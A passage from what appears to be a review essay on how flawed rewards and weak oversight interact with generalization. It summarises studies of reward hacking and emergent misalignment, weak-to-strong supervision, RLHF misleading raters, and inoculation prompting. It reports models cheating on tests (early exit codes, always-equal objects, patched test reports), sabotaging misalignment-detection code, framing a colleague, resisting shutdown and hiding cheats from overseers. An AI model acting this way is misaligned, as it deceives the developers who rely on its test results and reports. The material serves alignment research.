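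Hubinger had already written that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to assume that building an aligned model means finding an aligned loss function and a model that optimizes it. Turner also wrote a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his own current view. In it, a person watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. The agent could fool this person with a fake video display, but that doesn't matter if it learns to value gold coins. The Hubinger character accepts this in principle but expects that in practice designers will need more reward data, for instance to rule out a preference for silver coins and to discourage deception.

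This looser version still has two problems, but the outer one is much easier and most of the difficulty is in generalization. The reward still has to be reliable in the situations the agent encounters during training, even if it would fail elsewhere. If the person sometimes presses the button for a silver coin, each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to the coin.

A reader reviewing Turner's post agrees that loss functions do not directly determine a model's goals but rejects his optimism. The reader thinks this gives developers even less control over the result, which makes alignment harder. That seems the better conclusion until someone can predict which rewards produce which values. Turner himself calls predicting this the main unsolved problem, and he doesn't expect a precise theory of it in time. His argument is more convincing as an objection to demanding a perfect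 objective than as a reason to think an imperfect one will be enough.

If designers choose a reward for its effect on learning, they can't judge it without seeing what a model learns from it. A team writing rewards would not know whether it had finished until another team had trained models and examined their goals. Changing the architecture or data could also change which reward was best, so the coupling from the inner problem to the outer one (p in the earlier notation) would not be zero.

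The argument doesn't show that p is large. Turner agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad, and designers can follow that rule without inspecting a network. He also accepts that for chess designers can simply reward winning, because the whole game is visible and the rules define a win exactly. How far the two problems can be separated outside such cases depends on what networks learn from flawed rewards.

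### Anthropic's cheating experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model three ways to cheat on programming tests: ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counted as equal to anything, and changing the testing software's report to "passed". They did this using either synthetic documents that resembled ordinary training text or hints in the model's prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked.

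When the model learned to cheat during training, its scores on the study's misalignment tests rose, although training had not rewarded it for the behaviour those tests measured. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a reassuring answer. It also cooperated with malicious users. In 12 percent of attempts as a coding agent on the study's own software, it sabotaged code meant to help detect reward hacking and other misalignment.

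The researchers also tried several remedies. Keeping the model from cheating prevented the broader misalignment. Safety training on ordinary chat questions, with rewards based on human preferences, made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of tasks was effective. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable, was also effective. The model trained this way still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

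A flaw in the reward therefore affected much more than the behaviour it rewarded, and how much more depended on the rest of the training. With the inoculation prompt, broad misalignment rose only 10 to 25 percent as much as without it. If preventing cheating would eliminate the whole rise in both cases, fixing the reward would reduce misalignment four to ten times as much without the prompt as with it. The two remedies partly duplicate each other, an interaction like the one in the cost function with a positive c. The prompt is not a full substitute for a better reward, because the model still cheats on nearly every task.

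Calling the prompt an inner fix is questionable, though, because a reward for cheating no longer contradicts the instructions if they permit cheating. The prompt may have made the feedback more accurate as well as changed how the model generalized, just as the educational requests did for insecure code. The safety training doesn't raise this problem because it left the coding reward as flawed as before, although it did add new feedback.

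The synthetic documents also complicate the result, because they could have taught the model to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, as well as how to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that documents that explicitly linked the two affected the model's initial misalignment unless they were diluted to 1 percent of the training text.

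### Attempts to repeat it

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the possible cheats in the prompt. Once the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time, and its average score on three misalignment evaluations rose. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt kept the scores of cheating models close to those of models that had not learned to cheat.

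They then tried to provide the same protection before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Some of the difference came from the documents, which raised scores on one of the three evaluations before any reinforcement learning, but the gap remained significant without that evaluation.

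A developer who relied on what the model said about cheating would have expected the opposite result. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents of this kind can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. In a separate test, they trained models to associate reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. These models gave more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. In a divided project, a team preparing a model to withstand a flawed reward might therefore have to train the model on that reward to find out whether the preparation worked.

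Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute had more mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Most of the models learned to cheat, but misalignment was high on only some tests. In one test, a trading assistant could get its own programme expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. One version of OLMo 7B did this 65 percent of the time, but gave misaligned answers only 2.5 percent of the time on general questions like those of Betley and colleagues. Models in some control runs with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so part of the effect is uncertain.

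Golechha and colleagues' attempt at inoculation was inconclusive. Prompting the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but they agree that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

They also found an unexpected effect of the KL penalty, a common addition to the reward that lowers the score when a model's outputs become very different from those of the model it started as. With a larger penalty, OLMo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the cheat and showed more misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the penalty led the model to memorize the cheat. If so, a setting that doesn't specify what the designers want changed both what the model learned and how easily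 they could see it.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broad misalignment in two models that learned to cheat during training. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks without telling the models about any cheats, and the models found many on their own. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests were about the same as before training and almost always near zero.

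Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause misalignment by adding a prompt that condemned cheating in extreme terms. They expected that a model rewarded for disobeying the prompt might learn to disobey more generally. Cheating fell briefly but returned, and broader misalignment did not increase.

| Study | Models | Source of the cheats | Broad misalignment after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
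| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or hints | Rose on all tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, sometimes with documents | Clear rise |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, hints or both | Uneven, and high mainly on one test |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | The models' own exploration | Almost none |

Both models in the last study developed emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they were not immune to it. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that imitating reward hacks can cause it. The researchers fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. These models then gamed other evaluations and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also encouraged users to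 do harm and tried to avoid being shut down, though not every model became misaligned in ways so unrelated to the training examples.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a bad character, while a model that has to discover many different cheats might learn a collection of separate tricks. They also accept that their training may have been too weak. The four studies differ in their models, tasks and number of cheats, so comparing them cannot establish why their results differ. The comparison does show that the effect of a flawed reward on a model's wider goals varies, so a developer would have to measure it for each combination of model and training method.

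### The same flaw in different models

The model can also affect whether a reward works, so a reward that works for one model can fail for another. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which researchers can see this directly. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and write its answer into a program. The training reward depends on whether a test file reports success, but the model can edit that file or change the target. A separate check of the arithmetic, which is not used in training, shows whether the model solved the problem.

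When the researchers trained eight models directly on the flawed reward, six improved at the arithmetic without learning to cheat, so the reward was good enough for those models. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They had kept only solutions that passed the test file, so the same flaw that rewarded cheating also let cheating examples into the data. Fewer than 200 of the solutions, about 1.2 percent, were cheating examples.

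After this fine-tuning, with the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now learned to cheat and did so on 96 percent of problems in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20 percent of the time, but about 80 percent of the time when cheating examples made up 5 percent or more of a smaller dataset.

A team that tested the reward on the original six models would have approved it, but a small change by whoever prepared the fine-tuning data would have invalidated that approval for some of them. This is evidence that p is not zero when solving the outer problem means finding a reward good enough for a particular model.

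### Fixing one problem from the other side

Changing the reward can also repair a failure of generalization. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used Langosco and colleagues' maze game, where the agent gets a correct reward for reaching the cheese but learns to run to the upper right corner. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

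They then placed the agent in mazes with cheese in random positions and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 compared pairs of attempts, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. They returned the agent to the original mazes and finished its training with the new reward, which penalized it for heading to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. GPT-4 was right 77 percent of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, although it could solve the mazes itself only 10 percent of the time.

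With the new reward, the agents became better at finding cheese in unfamiliar positions for seven of the ten sizes of training region, and did about as well as before for the other three. The benefit depended on the training data. It was greatest when the cheese's position varied over a medium-sized region. It disappeared when the cheese never moved, because every path to the corner was then also a path to the cheese and no reward could separate the two. With large regions, the original reward already taught the right goal. This fix to outer alignment also required information about generalization, since the researchers designed the new reward from the agent's mistakes in new mazes.

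Restricting how training updates a model can also reduce reward hacking, without changing the reward. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied how a model's parameters moved during training on mathematical problems. The main directions of movement changed much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions found in clean training made models start exploiting shortcuts later and keep more of their ability to solve the problems. The method requires a clean run to supply those directions, so someone must first be able to tell honest solutions from shortcuts.

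## How the quality of oversight affects both problems

The flawed scores in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment came from test programs that a model could trick. When people or other models judge the outputs instead, they also make mistakes, and training teaches the model to follow their mistaken judgments as well as their correct ones. The harm depends more on whether the model can learn to predict the mistakes than on how many there are.

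### Fifty mistakes in a thousand judgments

Suppose two overseers judge the same 1,000 answers and each misjudges 50. One, the random overseer, makes mistakes that follow no pattern. The other, the trusting overseer, never looks up sources, so she approves 50 wrong answers that cite nonexistent sources but judges the rest correctly.

Both overseers are 95 percent accurate. For the overseer whose mistakes are random, the rule "approve correct answers" fits 950 of 1,000 judgments, and no other general rule fits more. A model could fit the other 50 only by memorizing them, which wouldn't help with new answers. For the trusting overseer, the same rule also fits 950 judgments, but "approve correct answers and answers with invented sources" fits all 1,000. Training favours the rule that fits better, so a flaw in the feedback becomes part of the model's objective.

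Extra judgments reduce only random mistakes. If five overseers each make random mistakes on 5 percent of answers, judge independently, and decide by majority, the error rate falls to about 0.1 percent. If their mistakes all come from trusting invented sources, the error rate stays at 5 percent because they misjudge the same answers.

Systematic mistakes do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers that the overseer judges. When the model can't find the right answer, the random overseer approves a wrong one 5 percent of the time, while the trusting overseer always approves a wrong answer that cites an invented source. The model gets more reward by inventing more sources, so the trusting overseer's error rate rises above 5 percent even though her habits haven't changed.

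Real overseers make both kinds of mistake. Random ones also do some harm, because they slow learning and a model can memorize them if it trains for long enough on few examples. But a team working on generalization needs to know which answers the overseer gets wrong, as well as how accurate it is overall.

### Weak models as supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to judge models that are better than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it could do with perfect supervision.

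Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. As EleutherAI, a research group that later worked with the same measure, points out, a student that perfectly copied its supervisor's judgments, flaws included, would score 0. In an image classification test, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42 percent of the gap.

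The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the figure from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
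| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10 percent, and almost never over 20 percent | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, which added about 10 to 20 percentage points |

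The confidence loss is an extra term in the training loss that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels.

Students nearly always outperform their supervisors, which is surprising because they were trained to reproduce the supervisors' labels. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. But plain fine-tuning recovered the least performance on the preference task, which is the closest to outer alignment. Developers use models trained on that task to reward other models, so poor generalization there gives those other models a worse training objective.

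### Errors that are easy to copy

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues interpret this as the student beginning to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

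They then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. In a simplified experiment with science questions, the supervisor used some of the features that a language model had computed, and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisor's judgments. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

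A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as the model in the invented example would.

On the language benchmarks, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate, for instance by flipping the labels of random questions or of the longest ones. Students generalized much better from some sets than from others. They learned errors confined to the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

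In another experiment, the researchers kept the labels unchanged but made them trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Since the labels contained the same mistakes, the damage those mistakes did must also have depended on how easily the student could predict them.

One of the study's more hopeful results was that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. These students had not been trained to imitate small language models, though. Future models will learn from huge amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human judge will say, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic.

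Developers could try to avoid systematic errors by using only judgments on easy cases, where overseers are reliable. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. In the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Restricting training to easy cases makes the feedback more accurate but requires the model to generalize further, which moves some of the difficulty from the outer problem to the inner one.

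### Weak supervision since 2023

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing theories of why students outperform their supervisors by the advantage they attribute to the student. The student may be able to represent more than the supervisor, it may train under stronger or different regularization (constraints that discourage fitting every detail of the labels), or its training may stop before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Developers can change only the last two without replacing either model.

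*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do, and finds that the main constraints are the supervisor and the student's training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The student should also not train for too long. For tasks that involve predicting a quantity, the paper proves that under certain assumptions a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, so a student that always agrees with its supervisor has no guaranteed gain.

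These results mostly concern new examples similar to the training data, whereas inner alignment is largely about unfamiliar situations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the data change, often leaving the student worse than its supervisors. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one, favoring the more accurate supervisors. It beat the alternatives by over 30 percent on unfamiliar data in image, text and preference tasks. Combining supervisors should help less when they all make the same mistakes, as with the five trusting overseers.

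Other researchers choose which labels to use. *DC-W2S* (2026) looks for the most useful subset of unreliable labels for training models that score steps of biological reasoning. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes checking whether the strong model already knows the right answer before trying to improve the weak supervision. If developers use that information to decide when to trust the overseer, the best feedback depends on the model they are training.

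The 2023 finding therefore still holds in its original setting, but it is no longer safe to assume that a strong student will at least match its supervisor. That depends on the supervisor's errors, the length of training and how much the new situations differ from the old ones.

### Human raters and convincing answers

In all these experiments, the student learned from a fixed set of labelled examples. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model can change its outputs to suit the people judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether this made the model more accurate or just more convincing.

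In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs. Trial raters had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

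| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

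Training barely increased how often the models' outputs were correct. The raters' error rate of 58.5 percent is higher than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so their mistakes can't have been random. On the questions, the trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote less readable programs with fewer of the common errors that people check for.

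It is now unclear how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and attributed much of the effect to bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that training cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 482. The model therefore usually couldn't have found the right answer, and the reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, so it was mostly learning to defend a guess.

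They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly along with the reward. When they took the information away again, accuracy was lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the added reasoning must explain part of the change. Because they removed the information from the model and the overseer together, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from worse oversight.

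Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from one reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model. They would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the programming result, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study is still evidence that a model can learn to exploit badly informed overseers, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in a well-built system.

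Catching only some misbehaviour can make the rest harder to see. Ngo and colleagues argue that penalizing the misbehaviour supervisors notice teaches a model which kinds go unnoticed. Suppose an overseer catches nine in ten crude cheats and one in ten subtle ones, and a cheat earns 1 point if it goes undetected and nothing otherwise. A crude cheat then earns 0.1 points on average and a subtle one 0.9. After training, the overseer might see almost no cheating and conclude that the model had become honest, when it had only switched to subtle cheats.

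### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

If overseers judge a model's written reasoning as well as its outputs, developers can specify good reasons and so meet the stricter standard of good feedback described earlier. But training against the reasoning can change what it shows, making it less useful for finding out what the model has learned.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers who follow it give up one way to specify what they want so that they can still use the reasoning to check how the model generalized. Whether to show graders the reasoning is therefore another training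 choice that affects both outer and inner alignment.

### When generalization makes up for weak oversight

So far, poor oversight has mostly made the inner problem worse. The interaction can also help, because a model that generalizes well depends less on the quality of its oversight. For example, with the smallest supervisor and largest student on the language benchmarks, plain fine-tuning left about 75 percent of the gap unrecovered, while the confidence loss left about 20 percent. Replacing the weak labels with correct ones would have recovered that remaining share in each case, assuming the confidence loss makes no difference when the labels are already correct.

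This is an interaction between a fix to the feedback and a fix to generalization. Unlike the educational requests for insecure code, the confidence loss changed what the model learned without making any label more accurate. It is part of the objective under definitions based on the loss function, but it belongs to the inner problem under the feedback definition. The two fixes partly duplicate each other, as the inoculation prompt and a better reward do, so teams that ignored the interaction would spend too much on better labels.

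The benefit largely disappeared when the supervisor's errors were easy to copy. When the supervisor's verdict was written into every question, the confidence loss recovered only about 5 percent of the gap on average, compared with around 80 percent normally. Good generalization can therefore compensate for some kinds of bad oversight much better than for others, and human overseers' mistakes may be easy for future models to predict.

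Burns and colleagues also stopped at measuring how well students predicted preferences. They left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow, in which another model is trained to maximize those predictions and might exploit their errors. They list this step as still to be tested.

Greater general capability may not help either. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates their reward. If the reward estimates are systematically biased, more accurate predictions make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

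Relying on generalization to make up for flawed oversight also assumes that part of the inner problem is already solved. Burns and colleagues assume that a pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own and so is not deceptively aligned before fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could calculate how much of the gap their students recovered. On tasks that no person can judge reliably, a developer would not have those labels, and a student that had copied its overseers' mistakes would look successful to those overseers.

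## Methods that change generalization while the reward stays fixed

If a flawed reward damaged only the behaviour it scores, a developer could leave the flaw in place and still get a mostly well-behaved model. The people writing rewards would then need to coordinate less with the people studying generalization. Several training methods try to limit the damage in this way by changing something other than the reward or the training answers.

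### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting kept most of the harm from spreading in Anthropic's cheating experiment. Developers add an instruction requesting or permitting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. They then train the model without changing the answers or the reward, and leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

Suppose the training answers are all in Spanish, but the developers want a model that speaks English. In fine-tuning, the loss on each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Without an instruction, the model might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. If the prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss 0.1. The training pressure on a word's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the instruction reduces it from 0.99 to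 0.10. Because the instruction already makes Spanish words likely, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

The model may learn little, or it may learn the behaviour as something to do when the instruction is present. In the first case, the behaviour should be hard to bring back after deployment, but in the second, a similar prompt could trigger it.

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues used it mainly to stop narrow training from having broad effects, while Wichers and colleagues tried to stop models from learning the flawed behavior itself.

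### Selective learning and emergent misalignment

In one test, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths answers in capitalized Spanish, then gave it unrelated questions and prompted it only to answer concisely.

| Instruction during training | Answers in capitalized English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

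The model in the top row had learned both habits, so it rarely showed one without the other. Each inoculated model mostly showed only the habit its instruction had not mentioned, but the effect varied with the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish gave capitalized English answers only 35 percent of the time.

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks on small tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. For insecure code, a longer instruction describing the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention them did not.

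The method stopped the flaw from spreading, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. A developer who wanted secure code would still have to correct the answers.

Another experiment tested whether an instruction works through what a model already associates with it. The researchers taught Qwen to speak German when told it was Alice and Spanish when told it was Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the earlier training about Alice, the same fine-tuning made Qwen speak German as Bob too. A version of the experiment with capital letters worked less consistently.

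The meaning of a training prompt does not always explain its effect. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and 25 percent after fine-tuning on lists of numbers generated by a copy instructed to love owls. Telling the model during training that it loved owls prevented the increase, and so did telling it that it hated owls, but telling it that it loved birds did not help.

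Developers need some idea of the flaw to write an instruction, but they may not need to find the bad examples. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 samples of secure code with 6,000 insecure ones whose prompts contained a secret trigger. An instruction saying that the model was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment, even though the instruction did not identify the trigger. An instruction that mentioned evil but not the token was much less effective.

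### Four flawed datasets

Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with training on unmodified prompts and adding a safety instruction only at deployment. They also tried irrelevant instructions during training, such as telling the model not to write code in C#.

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Instruction that helped | Result under ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that passes only this test | Fewer hacks and more correct solutions |
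| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always score higher | Reviews about ambiance score higher | Recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | The user's proposed answer is always right | The proposed answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B | Replies are persuasive but toxic | Write a mean reply | Less harassment and slightly more persuasion |

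In all four settings, the best instructions did better than adding a safety instruction at deployment. With two of the four coding instructions, Qwen wrote more correct solutions than before training, although every solution in its training data was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

Small changes in wording mattered. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. A developer who described the flaw slightly wrongly would have inoculated the model against the wrong behavior.

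Inoculation's protection also seemed to weaken with longer training in preliminary tests on the coding and toxic-reply data. Inoculation made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Models trained on clean data with instructions added did their tasks about as well as before, but the one trained on clean online replies became worse at following instructions in general.

### How much the instruction has to ask for

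To choose an instruction, Wichers and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Their reasoning fits in a short formula. Let a be how much of a trait the starting model shows under ordinary prompts, b how much it shows with the instruction, and r the amount that the training feedback favours. Training with the instruction moves the model from b to r, and some fraction k of the change carries over to ordinary prompts. The deployed model then shows

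a + k(r − b).

Suppose a model cheats 10 percent of the time, the feedback favours cheating 90 percent of the time, and k is 1. Ordinary training would raise cheating to 90 percent. With an instruction that makes the model cheat 80 percent of the time, training adds only 10 points, and the deployed model cheats 20 percent of the time. With a weaker instruction that produces 30 percent cheating, training adds 60 points, and the deployed model cheats 70 percent of the time.

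Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour generally protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could calculate one. This did not hold for the coding version of Qwen 2, which did not follow the instructions before training, yet some of them still protected it.

The same formula applies to traits the developers want to keep. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief, and it learned to be playful but not brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the instruction was to be playful, the model learned neither trait. Asking for playfulness had already made its answers more empathetic, so there was less empathy for training to add.

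Whether the two problems can be solved separately depends largely on k. Wichers and colleagues found that k was consistently close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits and instructions. If k is 1, each point that a worse reward adds to r still adds a point to the deployed model. The instruction subtracts a fixed amount of damage but doesn't make the model less sensitive to the reward, so anyone who changes the reward may have to choose a new instruction. A small k would reduce that sensitivity, but the useful skills in the training data would also carry over less. The formula roughly describes traits that the feedback itself favours, and it does not describe how training on bad code leads to bad answers about history or medicine.

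### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that standard tests of inoculated models would miss. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The copies again gave misaligned answers when given some harmless new instructions, such as to be a maximally truth-seeking AI, while the original model and copies trained on secure code did not.

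Another experiment used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Hitler when questions arrive in a particular format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time in that format. Inoculating with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying largely prevented this in nine of ten copies. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some copies. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar prompts revived it.

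These results support the explanation that models partly learn the behaviour together with the instruction. Testers also have more work, because a model that passes tests with ordinary prompts could still cause harm under a prompt that a customer writes.

Part of the problem may come from training on another model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained it on those answers. With the instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's wrong answers. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Using the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B. In another test, including the written reasoning behind the answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate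 it.

### Recontextualization

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so an instruction to cheat also makes it cheat more during training, as in Anthropic's experiment. A model rewarded for cheating gets little practice at solving the problems, so it learns less of the skill that the reward was meant to teach.

*Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification* (Azarbal et al., 2025) avoids this by using one prompt to generate the answer and another to update the model. The model answers an ordinary prompt, x, and the usual reward scores the answer. The developers then replace x with a modified prompt, x′, that permits the misbehaviour, and update the model as if it had answered x′. In the earlier formula for policy updates, the reward stays the same, but ∇ log π(answer | x′) replaces ∇ log π(answer | x). If the model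 cheated, the update mostly strengthens cheating in response to a prompt that allows it.

The perfect-labels experiment made the opposite change, deleting a permissive instruction before training, and hacking increased.

Tan and colleagues report that recontextualization can reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning. Like inoculation, it requires someone to know what x′ should permit. It may also add a risk of conditional misalignment. A model is usually less likely to give an answer under x′ than under the prompt that produced it, and Dubiński and colleagues found more conditional misalignment in fine-tuning when the training answers were less likely under the model. It is uncertain whether this finding applies to recontextualization in reinforcement learning.

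### Training on principles first

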